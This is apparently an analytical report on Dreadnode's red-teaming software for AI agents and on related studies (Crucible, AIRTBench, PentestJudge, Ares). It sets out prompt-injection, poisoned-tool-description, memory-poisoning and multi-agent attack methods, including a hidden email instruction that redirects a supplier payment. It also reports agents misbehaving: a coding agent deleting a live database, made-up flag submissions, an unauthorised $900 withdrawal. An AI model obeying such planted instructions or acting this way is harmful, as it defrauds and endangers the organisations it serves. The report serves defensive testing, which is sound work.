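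Much of the growth comes from types of attack that the May list lacked. The overview names 15 that need access to the model's weights, most of them gradient-based. It also adds model extraction, the kind of copying that Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's email filter, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Many of these additions won't apply to a company whose agents run on a rented language model. The total also overstates the variety, since seven of the 15 are versions of GCG.

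Longer catalogues also leave more combinations untried. Even the May version allowed more than 20,000 pairings of an attack with a transform for every goal, and the Llama Scout study tried at most 15. The agent's skill at choosing among them therefore matters more than the number available, but nobody has formally tested that skill.

Anyone can get many of the same attacks for free. Microsoft's PyRIT includes TAP, Crescendo and skeleton-key attacks, and Dreadnode took some of its transforms from PyRIT. NVIDIA's Garak runs from the command line, sends batches of prepared probes and checks the replies for signs of failure. With Promptfoo, the tester lists the targets and tests in a configuration file, which makes it easy to repeat the tests whenever the software changes. Dheekonda, who helped create PyRIT, writes with colleagues that their system differs from such tools mainly in how people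 use it, "not attack catalog".

An outside review, Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), supports part of this argument. It found PyRIT good at automated conversations, scoring and logging. But PyRIT produced no formal reports and had no official library of attack patterns, so users had to supply their own. It also couldn't run an agent's tools or check the agent's permissions, so it could only test how the language model inside an agent responds. Dreadnode offers ready-made goals, severity rankings and reports for managers, and its catalogue includes attacks on tools.

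The plain-English interface is probably the easiest part for others to copy. A general coding agent can already write a Python script from a description, and PyRIT is a Python library with public code, so a tester could ask such an agent to build much the same workflow. Dreadnode's agent also runs on a general model from another company. Dreadnode's advantage would then be maintaining the catalogue and recording every test, so that a customer can trace a finding to the exact message and reply and rerun the same script after a fix.

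## Testing the actions of an agent

Llama Scout had no tools in Dreadnode's study, so the software could grade only text. An agent's reply doesn't reliably show what the agent did. The building firm's agent could pay a thief and confirm the payment as if it were routine, or agree to move money and then never call the payment tool.

Two tests of a financial assistant in Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) show why it matters whether an agent carries out a harmful request or only agrees to it. In one, the agent withdrew $900 after the attacker presented the transaction as a trial run. In the other, the agent also behaved badly but moved no money. It agreed to get around a limit on viewing past transactions and asked for the user's private token, but ran no query in the exchange the company published.

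### What counts as evidence

Dreadnode's rule, according to its *Agentic Red Teaming Overview*, is to score what an agent does rather than what it says. The target has to return a list of the tool calls it made along with its reply. Each entry gives the agent, the tool, the arguments (the details the agent filled in, such as an amount and an account number) and the result. A model grades each attempt, but for most kinds of goal a high grade counts only if a dangerous tool ran. Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent* exempts goal hijacking and memory poisoning because it treats verbal agreement as the attack in those cases. The overview's claim that every finding requires a forbidden action is therefore slightly too strong.

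The simplest check uses the tool's name. For example, any call to a tool that dispenses controlled drugs counts. Other tools have everyday uses, so the software also checks the arguments. An email or a money transfer counts if it goes to an address or account outside the organization.

Dreadnode applies these argument rules automatically only in its own practice environments. Customers have to supply rules for their own tools. Without them, the software identifies dangerous tools by name alone, which would flag every payment at the building firm. The ready-made rule for transfers would also flag every payment, since every supplier's account is outside the firm. The firm needs a rule that compares the account in each payment with the one in its supplier register.

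All of this depends on the customer's system supplying a complete list of tool calls, because a call missing from the list can't count as evidence.

A planted marker gives the tester a more independent check. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* describes using unique strings that are harmless to leak as markers. The tester tries to get the agent to send one out, and the software looks for it in the agent's tool calls, in its output and on a collector, a server that the tester controls. The software also recognizes the marker in common encodings such as Base64. To test whether an agent will run an attacker's code, the tester uses a harmless command that contacts the collector, so a contact received there shows that the command ran.

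A tester with only the agent's web address and a key has to put the marker in the attack itself. A leak then shows only that the agent will pass on data it has just received, not that it will fetch a secret and send it out. An agent that quotes the marker while refusing might also register as a leak, because any match in its output counts, so a hit on the collector is better evidence.

### Where an attacker can reach the agent

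Dreadnode's software can insert an attack into a message to the agent, the content a tool returns, or a message from one agent to another.

**Documents and web pages** reach the agent as tool results. An older guide from Dreadnode lists places to hide instructions, including comments in a web page's code, a PDF's metadata and a row of a spreadsheet. The tester can add the instructions directly to the tool's result without sending a real email, but this skips any mail filter that might have stopped the message.

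**Tool descriptions and MCP servers** are harder to police because a server can change after a company approves it. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent much like the building firm's. A finance team connects it to an outside MCP server that validates bank details. A developer later edits the tool's description, without changing its name or visible summary, to tell the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to the validation request. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent sends the invoice summary and the server returns a normal-looking answer. Each step uses an approved tool and the analyst's own permissions.

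A rule against unapproved destinations would miss this leak, since the team had approved the server. A better rule would check what the agent sends. The tester could also plant a marker in one of the unpaid invoices and see whether it appears in the validation request. Dreadnode has a practice environment in which a poisoned description leads an agent to read a secret file. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* points out that one compromised server can affect every agent connected to it. That is a good reason to test shared servers early and again whenever a description changes.

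**Stored memory** lets an attack outlast the conversation that introduced it. In Dreadnode's older guide, the tester plants a false record in the agent's memory, asks a harmless question and reads the tool calls to see whether the agent followed the planted plan. For an agent that handles money, checking tool calls seems better than the newer exemption, which can count a purely verbal response.

To test whether an agent would leak **credentials**, the customer plants a decoy, a password or key that never worked, in the place where the company keeps its real secrets. The customer gives Dreadnode only the decoy's hash, a code computed from the string that doesn't reveal it. The software can then recognize the decoy if the agent leaks it.

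**Messages between agents** matter when a company splits a job among several agents. Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an intake agent that passes requests to a reconciliation agent, which passes them to a treasury agent that can transfer money. The treasury agent refuses a stranger's request to pay an unknown account, but makes the same payment when the request arrives as a routine note from the reconciliation agent.

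Dreadnode's attack for such systems is called ATLAS, short for Adaptive Topology-Level Attack Synthesis, and has nothing to do with MITRE's catalogue of the same name. According to Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming*, it works in a loop:

1. It estimates how strong the system is on six kinds of defense, such as limits on tools and resistance to delegated requests, and updates the estimates after each attempt.
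2. It chooses one of eight attack modes. Each mode combines a way of framing the request, a point of entry and a number of messages.
3. It gives more weight to modes that have led to real tool calls, and less to those that have only produced refusals.
4. If an agent agrees in words but no dangerous tool runs, it tries again through a message between agents.

The operator sets the number of attempts, 16 in one of the company's examples and 64 in another. When the software inserts text directly into a message between agents, a success shows that the receiving agent is vulnerable, but not that an outsider could get the text that far. The tester should therefore also try to start the same chain from the entry agent.

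### The OWASP list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after its Agentic Security Initiative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) credits hundreds of contributors and connects most of the risks to public incidents. The last column of the table below shows what Dreadnode tests for each risk.

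| Item | What goes wrong | What Dreadnode tests |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted instructions replace the agent's task | User messages, tool results, messages between agents |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | Tool calls and their arguments, poisoned tool descriptions |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended access, for example with leaked credentials | Handovers from agents with little access to agents with more |
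| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component turns out to be malicious | Software packages with look-alike names |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs an attacker's code | Tools that execute commands |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False records change later behavior | Shared and stored memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Messages that impersonate another agent |
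| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected systems | How far a failure travels along a chain of agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Persuasion techniques |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on its own or conceals what it does | Attempts to shift the agent's goal or reasoning |

The items overlap. Microsoft files its poisoned description under both ASI02 and ASI04, and the hidden instruction could also count as ASI01.

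Dreadnode says its tests cover all ten items, but the coverage is probably uneven. ASI09 concerns people who approve things they shouldn't, which an automated test can't measure without a human participant. For ASI10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the 2025 Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database without any attacker. Dreadnode's listed tests for ASI10 are attacks, so they may miss agents that go wrong without being attacked.

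A customer who asks for every test also won't automatically get every check. Six scorers, including ones for dangerous arguments and for the order of tool calls, need the names of the customer's tools or agents. If the operator doesn't supply those names, the software skips these scorers and lists what it skipped. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report untested categories as findings. By that standard, the list of skipped scorers belongs in the main report.

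### A supplier's email from start to finish

Suppose the building firm restricts its invoice agent to preparing payments and updating suppliers' details. A bookkeeper releases the payments each afternoon. The firm wants to know whether a hidden instruction in an email can still redirect money. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

The testers build a copy of the agent's surroundings. It has a mailbox of ordinary supplier emails, a set of orders, a supplier register and a payment tool that writes to a test ledger with no connection to a bank. They add an email from a timber supplier with an invoice for $4,180 that matches a real order. The supplier's account in the register ends in 3310, but hidden text in the email gives an account ending in 9054 and discourages the agent from mentioning the change.

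The attacker's goal is to get the agent to prepare a payment to an account that isn't the supplier's. The scorer reads each call to the payment tool and compares the account number with the register. A failed run might leave this record:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email | Newest message | The invoice, including the hidden text |
| 2 | Find order | Order 2207 | Timber, delivered, $4,180 |
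| 3 | Find supplier | The timber supplier | Account ending in 3310 |
| 4 | Prepare payment | $4,180 to the account ending in 9054 | Added to the afternoon list |

The agent then replies that the invoice matches its order and the payment is ready for release. Both statements are true, but the evidence of failure is the difference between the account numbers in steps 3 and 4.

Dreadnode's dashboard labels outcomes from the attacker's side, so "succeeded" means that the agent failed. The testers decide in advance what each label will mean here, then run the same email 50 times, starting each run from a fresh copy:

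| Outcome | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Prepared a payment to the account ending in 9054 | 4 |
| Partial | Changed the account in the register but prepared no payment | 3 |
| Held | Used the correct account, or set the invoice aside for a person | 41 |
| Error | Stopped because a tool timed out | 2 |

The attack succeeded in 4 of the 48 runs that finished, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%.

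The partial failures may be worse than they sound. If the agent changes the register, the payment for next month's genuine invoice will go to the thief and still match the register. A scorer that checks payments against the altered register will miss the theft too. The testers should compare payments with an untouched copy, and the firm may want to count any change to a bank account as a full success for the attacker.

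The finding shows the attacker's goal, the kind of attack, the doctored text, the agent's reply and the tool calls, with a link to the full record. Under Dreadnode's *Goal Categories*, tool misuse has the tag ASI02 and can rank as Critical, so the payment to the wrong account would be a Critical finding. The ranking would be the same for a payment of $4 or an attack that worked in 40 runs, and it doesn't account for the bookkeeper's role. A reviewer might lower the severity if the bookkeeper checks every account number against a reliable record, but not if the bookkeeper releases the whole list with one click.

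OWASP also recommends sending forbidden tool calls directly to the access controls, bypassing the model. Here the testers would submit a payment to the account ending in 9054 themselves. If the payment tool accepts it, only the model is keeping bad payments off the afternoon list, and the firm should add a check to the tool. The testers can keep the doctored email as a fixed test. Dreadnode advises customers to rerun such tests whenever they change the agent's tools, permissions or instructions.

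### Why these tests are hard to do well

Building a realistic copy is mostly the customer's job. Dreadnode supplies practice environments for finance, healthcare, software deployment and other settings, but none will have the building firm's order system or its odd supplier names. Dreadnode's *Tasks* explains how to package a custom environment with its services, instructions and a check for success. An optional trial run confirms that the check rejects the untouched environment and accepts a known solution. The guide doesn't explain how to check that the copy behaves like the real system. An agent might well act differently if the real supplier tool returns pages of old correspondence and the copy returns a single line. The firm can avoid some of this by connecting the software to a staging version of its own agent, provided that version returns its tool calls.

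Realistic tools can also have real effects. Palo Alto describes its $900 withdrawal as real and irreversible, which is a good reason to use a test ledger. Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access* says that in hosted evaluations the agent and the test environment run on separate virtual machines. By default, the agent's machine can reach only the test services, Dreadnode's own platform and the language models it needs.

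The environment's machine doesn't get the same default block. The building firm's copied payment tool could try to contact the bank if it still contains the bank's live address and the firm hasn't restricted its connections. Sandboxes can also reach the public internet by default when they aren't being used for an evaluation. Dreadnode has no complete log of the commands, file changes and outgoing connections inside a sandbox, so a customer can't fully reconstruct a side effect afterwards. This isolation doesn't cover an agent that the customer runs on its own servers.

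An agent's behavior varies between runs, so Dreadnode's search for harmful sequences of tool calls reruns each successful attack from a fresh state and keeps it only if it works again. This gives engineers faults they can reproduce, but it also discards rare ones. An attack that works one time in ten will fail a single rerun nine times in ten. Dreadnode's guide to testing agents sets no minimum number of repeats for estimating how often an attack works.

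In long tasks, a harmful tool call may come many steps after its cause. The software records tool calls in order and, in systems with several agents, shows where the attack entered and which agents passed it on. The search can also give partial credit for intermediate steps, such as reading a secret file before sending it anywhere. It needs that credit to distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from one that did nothing.

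The record shows the order of events, but it doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the payment. To check that, the testers would run the same task with a clean copy of the email and compare the results, but Dreadnode's guide doesn't include this step. In the guide's memory example, the testers also ask the harmless question immediately after planting the false record. In a real company, weeks of other work might come between the two, and the agent might summarize or overwrite the false record in that time. The test could therefore overstate the danger, or miss a false record that only matters when a particular supplier writes again.

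## How well AI attackers perform in Dreadnode's experiments

An automated test only finds weaknesses that its attacker is good enough to exploit. Most of what Dreadnode has published about AI attackers' skill is in three 2025 papers by its own employees. Two use Crucible, the company's practice site, to study attacks on AI systems. The third is about an AI agent that attacks an ordinary computer network.

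### How Crucible scores an attack

Crucible is a free collection of capture-the-flag challenges, in which solving a task reveals a secret string, called a flag, that proves success. In a typical challenge, a chatbot has hidden instructions that contain the flag and forbid revealing it, and the player tries to talk the chatbot into revealing it. In others, the player has to get a database assistant to show a private table, or change a picture so that an image recognition model mislabels it.

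Each challenge runs as a separate program. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from their own code, and Dreadnode provides sample Python code. When a player submits a flag, the site checks its cryptographic signature, so players can't realistically guess a valid flag.

This makes the scoring much more reliable than grading by a language model, which the Llama Scout study used. A chatbot under attack may make up a secret, but a made-up flag fails the check. But flags only suit goals with a definite end, so they can't measure how biased or dangerous a piece of advice is. They also don't show how the player got them, so copying a published solution earns the same credit as working it out.

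### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges that involve language models, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Just under 2% of attempts succeeded, but persistence helped a great deal. Users solved about 49% of the challenges they tried, counting each user's work on each challenge separately, though 41% of users never solved any.

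The researchers had to work out from the records who was typing and who was running a script. They divided each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 messages in total or more than 40 in any minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer messages. A statistical model trained on these clear cases looked for signs of automation in the rest, such as very regular timing, and two language models then read the suspicious sessions. The labels are approximate, as Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, and the researchers think the labels probably count some people with regular habits as scripts.

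| How the person worked | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and work by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

The paper says that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but 5.2% is really the share of cases (347 of about 6,630).

"Automation" here means the users' own code. Some scripts tried long lists of variations, and others adapted their messages to the replies. Mulla and colleagues don't report how many scripts used a language model to write the messages, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI attackers.

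Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8 for manual ones. These are probably averages per case, since they then add up to almost exactly the dataset's total. If they were per session, the 868 automated sessions alone would contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If they are per case, the 5% of cases with automation produced about three-quarters of all attempts, and people needed about 17 attempts for each solution when working by hand and about 680 when using scripts. The scripts probably did better because they made more attempts, since their individual messages were much less likely to work.

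The study can't rule out that the people who automated were simply more skilled. Writing a script takes some programming ability and a willingness to spend time on the problem, and both would help even without the script. Many of the other users were probably just looking around, since the median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges. The labelling also lowers the success rate for manual work, because anyone who gave up after a few messages automatically counts as working by hand. However, a script that succeeded within ten messages would count as manual too, which would raise that rate.

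The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap in success rates between people who automated and those who worked manually. If the people who automated had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48%, nearly the same as the overall manual rate. The remaining possible explanations are skill, persistence and the scripts themselves. To separate these, Dreadnode could ask the same people to solve similar challenges with and without scripts, in random order and with a limit on the number of messages.

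Mulla and colleagues suggest that scripts are better at systematic search and people at creative rephrasing. Their example of creativity is a player who got the flag on the 12th attempt by asking for the answer to a riddle about it. For systematic search, they describe a script that failed 613 times against Popcorn, a chatbot with access to a cinema's database. The script then misspelled the name of the private table and described the request as safe. The chatbot refused the request but listed the table's contents in the same reply.

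The examples are more convincing than the statistics on this point. People working by hand had a higher success rate on only five of the 30 challenges, and no more than about 15 people had automated any one of those five. The solving times are hard to use. The median was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but elsewhere the paper gives a median of 22 minutes for everyone who solved a challenge, which is longer than either. It also gives a manual solving time for Popcorn, although its own table shows that nobody solved Popcorn by hand. The researchers warn that the comparison is biased, because few people will write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

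### AI agents on the same challenges

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models, as agents working alone, on 70 Crucible challenges. These included attacks on image, audio and data models as well as chatbots. The largest group, 20 challenges, is labelled "prompt injection", though in most of these the player talks directly to a chatbot, which is closer to a jailbreak.

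Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human player. It could write and run Python code on a machine with internet access, restart that environment, and submit flags. It had up to 100 steps and couldn't give up early. The site limited how quickly an agent could send requests, as many real services do. Each model tried each challenge ten times, except GPT-4.5, which averaged about five tries because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

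| Model | Challenges solved at least once (of 70) | Share of all runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
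| Qwen QwQ 32B | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly consistent on the 43 challenges it could solve, succeeding in 328 of 430 runs (76%). On the challenges that Dreadnode rates as hard, it succeeded in 14% of runs, while no other model exceeded 3%.

The type of attack mattered as much as the model. The six strongest models averaged 49% on the prompt injection group. They averaged 11% on model inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs hidden information from a model's answers, and 7% on system exploitation, in which the attacker uses the model to get at the software around it. System exploitation may be the most relevant to a company with AI agents, because agents are connected to much other software.

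Twenty-four of the 70 challenges were not solved by any model. These include both audio challenges, half of the eight image challenges and two that require manipulating an agent with outside tools. Dreadnode rates four of the 24 as easy. The 24 also include Popcorn and Librarian, another database assistant, though about 40% of the people who tried each one in the earlier study had solved it. That comparison is a little unfair to the agents because Dreadnode replaced the language model behind both challenges with a newer one in late March 2025, and the agents probably faced the replacement.

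Weak models sometimes succeeded where stronger ones failed. In a challenge named Turtle, which only 4 of 69 people had solved, the player has to trick a model into running a forbidden command. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout each solved it in one run out of ten, each by a different method. Scout, which Dheekonda and colleagues later used as a target, needed the fewest steps. This is decent evidence that it helps to attack a system with several different models.

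#### Speed and cost

Dawson and colleagues emphasize that agents were more than 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges, but that figure is misleading. The people who solved the Turtle challenge took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, but this was measured from a person's first attempt to the successful one and included nights, weekends and any longer breaks. The agents' times cover only their successful runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time of 8.9 minutes on Turtle, for example, excludes the nine runs in which it failed.

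The agents are probably still much faster than people. On Piece of Cake, an easy challenge that few people would leave half-finished, people averaged about half an hour and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged less than half a minute, making it about 75 times as fast.

A run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $6.70 on average, compared with $0.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Dividing by the success rates gives about $14 and $0.77 per successful run, though Gemini's successes were mostly on easier challenges. Failed runs were the main expense. A failed run used nearly six times as much text as a successful one, and the most expensive failures cost more than $130. An agent that recognised a hopeless approach sooner would save much of this money, but the experiment did not allow agents to give up.

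The agents also submitted 73,182 wrong flags, with as many as 803 in a single run. Some were clearly made up, including one that contained a complaint about the limit on requests. A language model acting as judge might have accepted a few of the more convincing ones.

#### The software around the model

AIRTBench measured each model together with its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. To run code, the model had to put it between tags in a fixed format, and some models often got the format wrong. Qwen made formatting errors in 99.6% of its runs, so its two solved challenges are very weak evidence of how well it can attack. But formatting errors don't fully explain the differences in scores. Llama 3.3 made them in only 18% of runs and solved no challenges, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made them in 81% and solved 22.

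Dawson and colleagues don't claim that their harness was the best possible. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) later reported the security company Lasso's finding that the harness can influence red teaming results as much as the model does. A customer who reads that a test used a particular model therefore knows only part of what determined the attack's strength.

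### What newer models can do

All 12 models are long out of date, and Dreadnode doesn't appear to have published AIRTBench results for any model from 2026. Other tests suggest that current models would score far higher. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag tasks at least once in 12 tries, a measure that corresponds to the middle column of the AIRTBench table. Those tasks are conventional hacking problems, though, and a model that is good at them may be less good at manipulating another model.

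Longer attacks were still difficult for AI in the first half of 2026. Doroshenko also lists results for Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control network that the UK's AI Security Institute designed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 0.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens (fragments of text) and 1.4 steps with 100 million. The larger budget helped so much that low scores may partly reflect the testers' spending limits, and stronger models have come out since.

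Armadin's co-founder David Slater told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). But Slater, who sells AI attackers, also said researchers are still "very far away" from being able to measure how dangerous such agents are in a real environment. Crucible doesn't measure this either, because its challenges are self-contained puzzles that Dreadnode knows to be solvable. Someone attacking the building firm would first have to discover that the invoice agent exists and that it reads email.

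### Judging how an agent attacks a network

Flags and benchmark scores also don't show how the attacker behaved. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports research which found that attacking agents' behavior reveals more than their scores. When agents attack ordinary networks, their behavior can matter more to the client than their success. A bank that hires testers gives them rules of engagement, which limit the machines they may touch and the methods they may use. An agent that takes over the bank's network but crashes the payment system in the process has done a bad job.

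*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can check this kind of conduct. The attacker was a GPT-4.1 agent with the usual tools of a human tester. It had to gain administrator control over part of Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five machines with deliberate weaknesses. Runs averaged 138 tool calls, a lot for a person to read.

Human experts first broke the idea of a good test into a tree of requirements. At the ends of the branches are statements that a judge can mark as met or not met, and these fall into three categories:

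- **Operational objectives** cover what the agent achieved, such as moving from one machine to another.
- **Operational security** covers how discreetly it worked, for example whether it checked for security software before acting.
- **Tradecraft and thoroughness** covers persistence and range, for example whether it tried several techniques before giving up.

An objective such as "respect the agreed scope" splits into narrower statements, such as that the agent never touched a particular machine. Each statement has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. A client who cares most about avoiding disruption can give more weight to the statements about disruption.

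The judge is itself an agent. It receives one requirement at a time and searches the record of the attack for evidence, because the full record is too long for some models to read at once. Caldwell and colleagues tried 13 models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of a human expert. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines two fractions:

precision = requirements that judge and expert both marked as met ÷ all that the judge marked as met

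recall = requirements that judge and expert both marked as met ÷ all that the expert marked as met

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that answered at random scored 0.49. The published scores are apparently averages of this calculation over "met" and "not met". The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Overall F1 | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost per attack judged |
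|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | $14.20 |

The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the expert on 85% of requirements, but most of the requirements were objectives, which are the easiest to check without a language model. Software can usually confirm, for example, that an agent gained administrator control. The reason to use a language model is to judge conduct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.50 on operational security. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 in that category, and Caldwell and colleagues suggest using different models for different categories.

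#### Where the judges went wrong

In some runs, the attacker targeted an account that was off limits. Several open models used as judges read a handful of tool calls, didn't see the account, and marked the rule as obeyed with more than 100 calls unread. This error is worrying because many rules of engagement prohibit something, and a judge can only confirm that it didn't happen by checking the whole record. The stronger models searched the record for the account's name.

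Other judges misread the rules. The experts had forbidden brute-force guessing of logins, and some judges failed the agent for cracking stolen password data offline, which the experts considered different. Claude Sonnet 4 failed one run for scanning too little, although the rule only prohibited repeating scans. Caldwell and colleagues found that more precise wording fixed such mistakes. A customer could also make its rules more precise, but it would need to check the judge against a human expert for each new set of rules.

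The judges usually made the same mistakes each time, so taking a majority vote of several runs would probably not help much.

#### How far the agreement can be trusted

The study covers only three attacks, all by the same model on the same network. Each judge graded them five times, so the published margins of error, mostly around 0.05, show only how much a judge's grades vary on those attacks, not how well it would grade others. The human standard is also probably a little too high. Caldwell and colleagues report that similarly skilled experts never disagreed, but experts had also helped write the requirements and presumably knew what they meant by them.

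Cost is the stronger argument for automated judges. The researchers priced an expert's time at $120 an hour and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was 115 times cheaper, which implies about 47 minutes of human work per attack. A company that runs hundreds of attacks could use a model to judge them all and have a person check the rules that matter most.

### Simulated networks and automated defenders

Game of Active Directory is now a less demanding test for attackers. Horizon3 (2025), a Dreadnode competitor, announced in August 2025 that its system had fully solved the network in 14 minutes. The network is also public, so its solutions may be in a model's training data.

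Dreadnode's *Worlds* documentation describes software that now automatically generates synthetic networks for practice attacks, each with its own machines, accounts, weaknesses and possible routes of attack. A program or an AI agent then attacks the network. The software records each command, its result and how the network changed, so that a user can replay the attack, score it or use it to train a model. According to Dreadnode's *Training integration*, a model can also train inside the simulation and receive rewards as it makes progress. CrowdStrike could use this to train its own attacking model, Red Tempest.

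At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, Dreadnode researchers presented a related system, Ares, in which AI agents attack a network while other agents try to work out what is happening. It runs on a heavily modified version of Game of Active Directory, with the names, accounts and structure changed to stop models from relying on remembered solutions. A coordinating agent directs seven specialist attackers, because a single agent with more than 100 tools kept losing track of what it had tried.

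Ares scores its defenders, who see only the network's logs and alerts, against a record of what the attackers did. Ordinary software builds that record from the output of the attackers' tools and includes only confirmed results, so an agent that merely claims to have taken over a machine gets no credit. The record works somewhat like the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise, but it covers a whole attack.

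The researchers also found a way to repeat a test, even though the attackers never behave the same way twice. They save the logs from an attack and replay them to the defenders at the original speed. If the score rises after a change to the defenders, it can't be because the second attack was easier.

The first defending agents performed poorly. Two or three broad log searches could return more text than the model could handle, and the agents tended to stop after finding one compromised account. The researchers then let the defending system rewrite its own instructions and tools over six rounds. On attacks it hadn't seen during those rounds, its overall score rose from 54% to 72%, and its score for reconstructing the order of events rose from 20% to 68%. This is better evidence of progress than a rise on familiar attacks, although the attackers and the practice network still came from the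 same system.

In the demonstration at the conference, the attackers took control of one section of the network in under seven minutes and compromised three in 34 minutes, at a cost of $8.41. The defenders detected 91% of the attackers' actions. But the attackers got three of the four logins they stole just by reading passwords that someone had left accessible. The defenders noticed activity connected with two of those thefts and classified it as routine file access and a service starting.

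## How testing fits with guardrails, monitoring and a shutdown control

A company runs attack tests before it puts an agent to work or releases a new version. Once the agent is handling real invoices, the company depends on other controls. Guardrails check each request, a record of the agent's steps shows what it did, and a shutdown control lets someone stop it. CrowdStrike already sells all three kinds of control and is buying Dreadnode for the testing.

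| Layer | When it acts | What it can catch | What it misses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Before release and after changes | Weaknesses that the tester's attacks can reach | Attacks that nobody tried | Dreadnode |
| Guardrails | During each request | Messages and tool calls that break a rule or look malicious | Attacks that look harmless | Falcon Guardian, Fiddler's Centor models |
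| Record of steps | During and after the task | Mistakes, unusual behavior and where they began | Anything the software didn't record | Falcon Guardian, Falcon Observe (now Fiddler) |
| Shutdown control | After someone notices a problem | The agent's next actions | Harm already done | AI Kill Switch in Falcon Guardian |

Falcon Guardian and its Kill Switch are on sale now. Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects to make the two acquired products generally available by the end of January 2027, in the same quarter it expects to close the deals. That leaves little time to rebuild either product, so customers will probably get something close to the existing software at first.

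### Falcon Guardian and the guardrails from Pangea

CrowdStrike's guardrails began with Pangea, which it bought in 2025. According to Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike acquires Pangea, builds out its security AI agent portfolio*, CrowdStrike said the purchase would let customers see and control their agents and block prompt injection. The resulting product, Falcon AI Detection and Response, went on general sale that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). In March 2026 CrowdStrike added protection on endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices) and a search for AI tools that staff use without approval. Falcon Guardian, which replaced the product on 1 September, also lets security teams block agents they haven't approved.

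Guardian monitors an agent in three ways, according to a release from the Barcelona conference (CrowdStrike, 2026). It uses hooks, which are points in the agent's software where other code can run, such as just before a tool call. It also inspects network traffic on the device, and its sensor detects which programs start there. Data from each source can be checked against the others. For example, if an agent reports that it only read an invoice, the sensor may still show that it opened a file of passwords.

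CrowdStrike argues that the device is the best place to watch an agent because the agent reasons, plans and runs code there. This is only partly true of an agent that uses a rented model, since the model runs on the provider's computers. The invoice agent's most important action, a payment, might also happen in an online accounting system, in which case the device would show little more than a network request. For software that runs in the cloud, CrowdStrike has a separate version that looks for prompt attacks, data leaks and policy violations in requests that follow OpenAI's format.

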